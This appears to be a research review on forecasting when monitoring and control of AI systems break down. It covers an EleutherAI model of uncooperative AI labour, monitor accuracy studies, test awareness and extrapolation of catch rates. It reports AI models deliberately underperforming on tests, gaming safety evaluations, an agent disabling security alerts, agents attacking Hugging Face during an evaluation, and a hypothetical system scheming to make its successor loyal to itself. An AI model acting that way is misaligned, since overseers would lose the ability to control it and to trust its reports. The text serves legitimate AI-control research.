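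EleutherAI acknowledges that some uncooperative behaviours spread better than others, and that these will make up more of the pool with each generation, raising its average rate of propagation. The rate could also fluctuate, for example after a system discovers a new way to influence training data and before developers block it. When EleutherAI added fluctuations of 20% to leakage and self-propagation, the proportion of worlds that ended well fell from 35% to 29%, or to 25% if extreme fluctuations were more common. With fluctuations of 40%, it fell to 27% and 20% respectively. Fluctuations worsen the results because a bad period can cause a permanent loss of control, which later good periods can't reverse.

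### Leakage and the response to it

Leakage could rise as systems take on broader goals. Asking a model to raise a benchmark score leaves little room for conflict with safety, but asking it to increase a company's market share might lead it to hide risks or break the law. EleutherAI finds this plausible but keeps leakage constant, partly because the audits behind its estimate already included conflicting incentives. Leakage could also fall if AI systems are more careful developers than people.

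The model also assumes that nobody changes policy in response to bad news. But a company that saw misbehaviour rising would probably move staff and computing power into safety work, which could keep the share well below 25%. *Systems dynamics model for pausing AI* does include a political response, in which harm leads to public concern and then to regulation. Each step takes time and passes on only some of the pressure. In a small version of that model, regulation stops exponential growth only if the gap between AI's capacity and the limits on it produces new limits faster than capacity accelerates. This condition is a useful way to state the problem, but the model's numbers come largely from intuition, and the sensitivity of its results has not been tested.

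Some omissions make EleutherAI's model too pessimistic and others too optimistic. The model leaves out control measures that can limit what an uncooperative system is able to do even if nobody detects its misbehaviour. It also assumes that repair never hits cooperative labour by mistake, which leaves out the harm from false alarms. A large uncooperative pool might attack the cooperative pool directly or overwhelm its capacity for repair, so EleutherAI considers the model much less informative above 10%. The 25% figure should be read as a sign that the uncooperative share crosses that threshold, since the model isn't built to predict what happens to the share afterwards.

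Little published criticism addresses this model in particular, but a familiar objection to the whole approach is that precise numbers can make a poorly understood idea look settled. *Systems dynamics model for pausing AI* describes this objection and replies that having to choose numbers exposes assumptions people had not noticed. Both points apply here. The equations show that halving a single rate changes the conclusion, but a reader who remembers only "25%" would be far too confident.

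### The comparison with AI 2027

The scenario *AI 2027* describes a much more abrupt failure. A system called Agent-4 actively works against its developers, unlike its predecessor, Agent-3. It deliberately underperforms on some safety research and plans to make the next system loyal to itself. EleutherAI represents this change as a jump in leakage to 0.9, meaning that 90% of the effort to build cooperative systems produces uncooperative ones.

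At that rate, the uncooperative share approaches 100% by the time AI labour is 100 times human labour. But the jump is easier to notice than a gradual decline. Even monitors that catch only 10% of misbehaviour would record a large increase, because the new systems wouldn't have had time to get better at evading detection. Observed misbehaviour would then fall as their evasion improved. The scenario includes a similar warning, when tools for reading the system's internal activity show signs of trouble.

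Recovery is much harder with leakage this high. In the simple steady-state formula, keeping the uncooperative share of labour at 10% requires repairing about 36% of uncooperative labour when leakage is 0.062, and about 89% when it is 0.9. EleutherAI finds that in the full model, repair and monitoring would both have to become about 30 times as effective to hold the share just above 10%.

In the version of the scenario that ends well, the developers slow AI progress to about a tenth of its speed and increase the share of their resources devoted to safety, by a factor that EleutherAI estimates at ten. If ten times the investment produces about three times the results, the slowdown and the added investment together have a roughly 30-fold effect, which matches the requirement. This is weak support for either account, because EleutherAI had to infer most of the numbers from a story, and a leakage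 rate of 0.8 or 0.99 would have given a very different answer. EleutherAI thinks leakage probably changes too little in its own model and too much in *AI 2027*.

### Towards an early warning system

EleutherAI describes the model as a proof of concept and hopes to develop it into an early warning system for loss of control. The system would make forecasts from regular measurements of misbehaviour, so that companies and governments could act before the uncooperative share became dangerous. It could also help them avoid unnecessary restrictions if the trend was safe.

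One objection is that uncooperative systems would hide the evidence. EleutherAI replies that deception corrupts measurements first, while the underlying rates of leakage and propagation are harder for a deceiver to change. This is only partly reassuring, because developers need measurements to repair problems, so corrupted data would soon affect the real share too. The measurement system would be most reliable if it started while cooperative labour was still dominant, and re-scoring old models with newer audits could show how much earlier audits had missed.

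A single rate of misbehaviour might also be the wrong thing to track. A system could behave well on almost every task and sabotage only the few that mattered most, which would barely change the rate. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) proposes measuring whether a system pursues goals its developers didn't intend, whether it can cause harm by pursuing them, and whether it can continue despite monitoring. A rise in all three would be more alarming than the same number of unrelated mistakes.

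Some of the data could come from outside the AI companies. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts about detecting loss of control from public information. They recommend collecting conversations that users publish, a method the Centre for Long-Term Resilience has already used to document hundreds of incidents. They also want an international monitoring body independent of AI developers. But public reports can't supply the rates the model needs, since nobody knows how many uneventful conversations went unpublished, and the number of reports will rise as more people use AI. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that public information isn't enough to detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence, and that companies hold many of the most useful records.

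Testing a complete warning system would be harder still. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the evidence so far concerns particular capabilities and doesn't show that current systems could cause a full loss of control. Without past cases of such a loss, nobody can check how often a warning system would have been right. Researchers can instead test the model's intermediate predictions. The most useful is probably that observed misbehaviour will start to accelerate as AI takes over more of its own development, unless companies put more effort into safety. A rise alone wouldn't confirm the model, because harder tasks or better monitors could also cause one. The evidence would be stronger if researchers could trace the additional misbehaviour to earlier AI systems.

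## How far the estimates can be extrapolated

Every predicted breakdown point extends a curve beyond the systems that researchers have measured. The argument for doing this has five premises:

1. Capability largely decides whether oversight succeeds, so it is the right thing to plot.
2. The overseer and the overseen system both perform at their best in the test.
3. The curve keeps its shape beyond the tested range.
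4. Tests resemble the conditions in which companies use the system.
5. The failure rates that tests can measure tell us something about much rarer failures.

None of these assumptions holds completely. Uncertainty about the curve's shape mainly widens the range of plausible breakdown points, but a system that holds back in tests makes control look safer than it is.

### Capability as the axis

A capability gap is a good predictor of oversight only if more capable overseers do better. The nine monitors in *The Oversight Gap* cast some doubt on this. (The title refers to how far a monitor falls short of the best achievable score, not to the shortage of oversight that Chan and colleagues want to track.)

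In the main experiment, a customer asks an assistant for a personal detail, such as a delivery address. The assistant gives either the right value or one leaked from another customer, and a monitor reads the exchange and decides whether to block it. The score is the average of the catch rate and the share of innocent exchanges that the monitor lets through. A coin toss scores 50%, and no monitor that reads a single exchange can score more than

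½ + ½ · TV

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how different innocent and leaking exchanges look. If the leaked value is another plausible address, the two look the same, TV is 0, and even a superhuman monitor would score 50%. If the assistant gives a blood type as the address, TV is 1, and a 20-line program that checks whether the value fits the field scores 100%.

The nine models, which ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, averaged only 60.9% in this easy case. Each scored 30 to 49 points below the achievable score, and the more capable models did not do detectably better. Several of the most capable were among the worst because they gave nearly the same verdict every time. However, the sample is small, and all of these models are now old.

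Adding one sentence to the instructions, asking whether the value was of the right kind for the field, raised the average of seven of the models from 58.9% to 83.8%, which closed 61% of the gap to 100%. Nobody has explained the remaining 16.2 points, and capability could account for them. The paper withdrew its earlier claim that the shortfall was independent of capability.

In the harder case, where a single exchange contains no usable evidence, the monitor needs something to compare it with. These are the average scores:

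| What the monitor received | No comparison rule | Comparison rule |
|---|---|---|
| One exchange | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| A second run of the same request | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The customer's true value (six models) | 68.2% | 100% |

For the 50.4% result, the monitors had to imagine the second run, which did not help. In the other rows, models of unchanged capability gained 24 to 32 points when given a rule for what to compare. A curve measured with poorly instructed monitors could therefore place the breakdown point at much too low a capability level.

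Capability still matters. METR's monitors all had the same set-up, and those with longer time horizons caught more. Good instructions also help some models much more than others. On a second task, detecting whether an assistant had simply agreed with the user, models' scores ranged from 50% to 100% when they had both the second run and the rule, and GPT-4o did worse with the rule than without it. The leaks in these experiments were accidental, whereas a capable adversary could choose actions that leave ambiguous evidence, which would lower the best achievable score for every overseer. Capability probably belongs on the axis, but each curve holds only for the evidence and instructions that the overseer had.

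### Weak elicitation and deliberate underperformance

Control looks safer than it is when the overseen system underperforms in a test, and less safe than it is when the overseer underperforms. METR's monitoring study may well have had both problems, since more elicitation could have improved the performance of both its agents and its monitors.

For the overseen system alone, the direction of the error is clear. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model a series of tests that look for increasingly dangerous abilities. The estimate is the highest level of danger that any test detects. In their model, a test can miss an ability but can't detect one that isn't there, so the estimate is a lower bound. If the true level is y, the chance that the estimate is no higher than x is

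F(x) = exp(−∫ₓʸ r(u) du)

where r(u) is the sensitivity of the tests at level u. If the sensitivity is a constant k, the estimate typically falls short of the truth by about 1/k.

Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 10, danger rises by one level per period, and a company wants to know when a system passes level 5. The figures below are illustrative, and the sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 are the values that reproduce the paper's results.

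| Sensitivity of the tests | Average delay before detection | Chance of never detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 at every level | 0.5 periods | about 0 |
| 0.5 at every level | 1.5 periods | 8% |
| 2, but 0.1 above level 6 | just under 0.5 periods | 9% |
| 0.5, but 0.1 above level 6 | 1.3 periods | 41% |

The average delay counts only the cases that the tests eventually detect, so the last row looks better than it is. If each level were one doubling of the time horizon and each doubling took four months, a delay of 1.5 periods would last six months.

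If a system gets past an overseer in a test, that shows it can beat that overseer, but not that it would beat a better one, or the same one with better instructions. A system that fails every time may still be able to get past the overseer, because the testers may not have brought out its best performance.

Bova and colleagues expect tests to become less sensitive at higher levels of danger, partly because systems may deliberately underperform when they recognise a test. The ability to recognise tests is already common. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mixture of records from tests and from real use and asked which was which. They measured AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model scored highest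 in each of the three commercial families. Scores rose from 0.78 to 0.83 for OpenAI's models and from 0.76 to 0.89 for Anthropic's.

These scores are probably an upper limit on what the same models would notice unprompted. They also depend on the method. Li and colleagues found that questions chosen to bring out one model's ability could understate another's by up to 0.08, more than OpenAI's whole gain across three models, so they chose questions separately for each model.

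A model's size is a poor guide to how well it recognizes tests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that, across a range of open models, AUROC rose by only about 0.07 for every tenfold increase in parameters, while training a model to follow instructions added 0.05 to 0.17. Test awareness can also spread quickly between developers. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

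Many models also write, unprompted, that they may be in a test. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. OpenAI found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about how a task was graded or overseen as their reinforcement learning progressed, even though this training was for capabilities. Counting remarks probably underestimates how often models are aware of tests, because Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 is sometimes aware of a test without saying so.

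Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026) studied whether six OpenAI models respected warnings during long tasks. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured made a large one, in a direction that depended on whether the description was correct. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that models that made their own guess about what the test measured succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they guessed correctly and in 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions.

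A newer model may respond differently. For the LessWrong forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two versions of Claude Fable a task with a tempting shortcut. Adding a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced shortcut-taking from 34% to 7% in Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% in Fable 5.1. The result comes from a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice became less sure of the original interpretation after a reader's comment. If the result holds up, the effect of that added line grew sharply from one version to the next.

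Defenders of control tests usually point out that the testers tell the model to misbehave, so the tests still work on a model that behaves well only because it recognises a test. A model could still let itself be caught so that its developers keep using a weak overseer. Training models specifically to evade the overseer would make this harder, but few published tests have done it.

### The shape of the curve

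Even with perfect measurements, small differences in slope can produce very different breakdown points. Suppose that the log-odds of a catch are

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 3 − bd

where p is the catch rate, d is the capability gap in doublings of the time horizon, and b sets how quickly oversight weakens. With no gap, the overseer catches about 95% of attempts. If the data are compatible with any b between 0.3 and 0.7, the catch rates are as follows.

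| Gap in doublings | b = 0.3 | b = 0.5 | b = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 92% | 91% |
| 2 | 92% | 88% | 83% |
| 4 | 86% | 73% | 55% |
| 6 | 77% | 50% | 23% |
| 10 | 50% | 12% | 2% |

The catch rate reaches 50% at a gap of 3/b doublings, which could be from 4.3 to 10. If the overseer stays the same and the system's time horizon doubles every 4 months, the catch rate will reach 50% in 17 to 40 months. If the doubling time could also be from 3.6 to 7 months, the range widens to between 15 months and almost six years.

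A test at a small gap does little to narrow this range. At one doubling, the steepest and shallowest curves differ by less than 3 percentage points, which is about the standard error of a test with 100 runs. The range is narrower in absolute terms under a stricter tolerance. If a company accepts at most a 10% chance of missing an attempt, control breaks down after about 5 to 11 months at the 4-month doubling time.

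The calculation also assumes that the log-odds fall in a straight line. Subtracting a further 0.05d² from the log-odds of the shallowest curve lowers the catch rate at two doublings from 92% to 90%, which few tests would detect, but moves the 50% point from 10 doublings to 5.3. A new ability that made evasion easier could bend the curve this way, and a new monitoring method could bend it the other way. The available data can't rule out either, since the models in the Elo games were at most 274 points apart and METR's tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. EleutherAI's dynamical model is similarly sensitive, since halving one poorly measured input changes its conclusion.

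The strongest argument for extrapolating is that time horizons have grown roughly exponentially for years, despite large changes in how companies train their models. But time horizons measure capability. Nobody has a comparably long series of catch rates, so we don't know whether they follow any regular curve.

Capability forecasts have needed large revisions too. Estimates of the doubling time have fallen from about 7 months to 4 and then to 3.6. If control by an overseer whose capability stays fixed breaks down once the AI is six doublings ahead, those revisions alone would have moved the breakdown from 42 months away to 24 and then to 22.

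METR's near-worst-case projection for OpenAI's models in April 2026 was about 13 hours, but by May it estimated at least 16 hours for an Anthropic model. The projection covered only OpenAI, and METR's actual bound was 20 hours, so it wasn't strictly wrong. Statements about what models can't yet do can become outdated even faster. peralice reported signs of an ability in Fable 5.2 just four days after describing it as one that current models lacked.

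Some of these errors put the breakdown point further away. Oversight methods can improve as unexpectedly as the systems they are meant to check, as when Anthropic's automated researchers closed almost the whole gap on one weak-to-strong test within days. The record is therefore a clearer reason to widen the estimated ranges than to move the dates earlier.

### Tests and real use

Tests can misjudge real behaviour in either direction. All six models that Hsu and Arnesen studied respected warnings less often in the test than in comparable cases from real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae. The real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Models mentioned being tested in 4.6–23.5% of those cases, compared with 57.0–83.7% in the test.

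The six models scored 10 to 37 points lower in the test than in real use, which is the opposite of the usual fear that a model will behave well only while it is being watched. The sample is small, and the tests and real cases were only approximately matched. But so wide a spread makes real-use scores hard to predict from test scores, whether models do better or worse in the test. If every model had scored 20 points lower in the test, a company could add 20 points to correct for it. With this spread, a model that scored 46% in the test might score anywhere from 56% to 83% in real use.

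The test was more reliable for ranking the models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better test scores also tended to behave better in real use. It also warns that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Testers therefore have to keep improving their tests just to keep them as realistic as before.

Many tests also leave out the length and complexity of real work. In a paper of 13 November 2026, Anthropic argued that single prompts and refusal rates may not show how a model behaves as a conversation develops, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Similarly, a monitor that works well on short records of an agent's activity could do worse on a record covering a week.

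Some failures in 2026 happened during tests. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an OpenAI evaluation meant to measure what they could do, and OpenAI had reduced their tendency to refuse cybersecurity requests. Because the agents reached a real company's systems, at least part of the failure lay in how OpenAI had set up the test, which a more capable monitor wouldn't have corrected.

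Infobae describes another case in which one of OpenAI's internal agents switched off security alerts. A user had told it not to send messages on Slack, and it took this to include notifications from the monitoring system. This looks like a misunderstanding that a more capable agent might have avoided. Anyone who fits a curve by assuming that every failure of oversight results from the overseen system's greater ability would misinterpret this case.

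Still, a failure that starts with a configuration error can depend on capability. As a rough approximation,

chance of an incident = chance of a flaw in the set-up × chance that the system finds and uses it

Sloppy set-ups that lead to few incidents with weak agents may lead to many more with stronger ones. Suppose one set-up in ten has a serious flaw and agents exploit it 5% of the time, so the chance of an incident is 0.5%. If the next generation exploits such flaws half the time, the chance rises to 5%, even though the engineers are no more careless. Halving the number of flaws would reduce it only to 2.5%.

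The blogger thezvi emphasizes the models' aims more. He welcomes control as an extra layer of defence, but considers a model fundamentally misaligned if it completes its tasks by getting around instructions and restrictions whenever it can. If he is right, the number of incidents depends on how often systems try to get around restrictions as well as on the capability gap, and a catch rate measures only how many of those attempts are caught.

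Investigators can learn about the breakdown point from an incident only if they know whether an overseer was watching, what it could read and whether it would have raised an alarm. They could test whether an alarm would have been raised by running different monitors on the incident's records. Business Standard reports that OpenAI has begun testing its monitoring systems on recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by agents to evade or disable monitoring.

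Incidents can also make tests more realistic. After several incidents involving a model that worked for long periods, OpenAI paused its internal use of the model and built new tests from the failures it had observed. It says that a test should match the mix and length of real runs, and that improvements on the new tests led to safer behaviour in use. This is encouraging, but tests built from past incidents cover only the failures that somebody noticed, and unnoticed failures matter most for control.

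### Failures too rare to measure

If a system fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Even with no failures in 300 trials, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1%. A single failure would raise that limit to about 1.6%. Lowering it to 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. At one attempt a day, a reactor-style standard would require a miss rate of 1 in 3.65 million, which would take about 11 million trials to demonstrate.

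Even these numbers assume independent trials, but many runs of the same task may repeat the same success or failure. METR's monitoring study, for example, combined six main tasks with nine side tasks. If 300 runs covered only 15 tasks, and each task always gave the same result, the runs would provide no more evidence than 15 trials. Observing no failures would then be compatible with failure on as many as 18% of similar tasks.

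One way to do better is to measure how close each trial came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely a model is to produce an unwanted answer to each question in a test, even if that probability is tiny. It then uses the highest of these probabilities to forecast how the model will behave over a much larger number of questions. The mathematics comes from extreme value theory, which deals with the largest values in a sample, such as the worst flood in a century.

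*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies the same idea. If a random question has a probability F(τ) of carrying a risk no higher than τ, the chance that at least one of n questions exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

If one question in 10,000 exceeds the threshold, a test with 300 questions has only a 3% chance of including one, but 10,000 users asking one question each have a 63% chance. The paper tested this kind of extrapolation on 7,725 questions, using 30% to make the forecast and the rest to stand in for real use. All of them were paraphrases of the same 309 questions, so the forecast wasn't tested on anything very unfamiliar.

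*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* covers an increase in the number of questions but not a change in their kind, which is the main limit of these methods. An AI system that wants to evade its overseer doesn't pick its actions at random from a test set. It may look for the one action in 10,000 that the overseer would miss, and then the average rate of such actions is of little use to a company.

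Testers can also search for rare failures by training an adversary or using an automated attacker. This needs far fewer trials, but according to the same paper, it can find failures too rare to come up in practice, and can miss common ones if testers search in the wrong place. For control, a failure that never comes up by chance still matters if a capable system could find it. A search can show that an overseer is unsafe, but it can't show that one is safe because it gives no failure rate.

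### Claims that need less extrapolation

Short-range forecasts are much less sensitive to these problems. In the log-odds example, the plausible catch rates range from 91% to 94% at a gap of one doubling, but from 23% to 77% at six doublings. A company that repeats its test on each new model, with the same overseer, needs to predict only the next step and can correct its curve before predicting another. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* suggests similarly updating forecasts for deployed models as usage data arrives. A sudden change between generations could still make a forecast wrong, but the company would find out at the next test unless the new model hid the change.

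Comparisons between overseers are also fairly robust. If two monitors read the same runs at the same false positive rate, poor elicitation of the agents affects both, and the better monitor will often still be better in real use. The comparison doesn't need a capability scale, but it does need the right task, because experiments in *The Oversight Gap* showed that a procedure that gives excellent results with one combination of model and task can be useless with another.

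A bound can hold even when the estimate behind it is poor. If a system often gets past a well-prepared overseer in tests, a company should treat the capability gap between them as unsafe, whatever the rest of the curve looks like. A system's failure to evade the overseer is weaker evidence that a gap is safe, because testers may not have elicited the system's full ability, or it may have underperformed deliberately.

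Bova and colleagues recommend registering new tests in advance, along with the results that would be likely if current estimates were accurate and those that would be likely if they were biased. In the log-odds example, a catch rate of about 89% at three doublings would support the shallowest curve, and a rate of about 71% would support the steepest. A test with 100 runs could usually tell these apart, and at a doubling time of 4 months, a company with a fixed monitor could run it within a year. Registering a prediction also makes it harder to explain away a bad result by choosing a different slope or tolerance afterwards.

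Some outside assessments are starting to work in this way. OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November 2026, according to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, who argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Apollo Research, one of the four, will assess four claims stated beforehand:

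- training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions;
- strong tests do not bring out such behaviour;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Apollo will publish its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings simply because they are unfavourable. The claim about detectability comes closest to a prediction about a catch rate. It would be easier to test if OpenAI also stated the catch rate it expected, the false positive rate, and how much more capable a model could become before the claim stopped holding.
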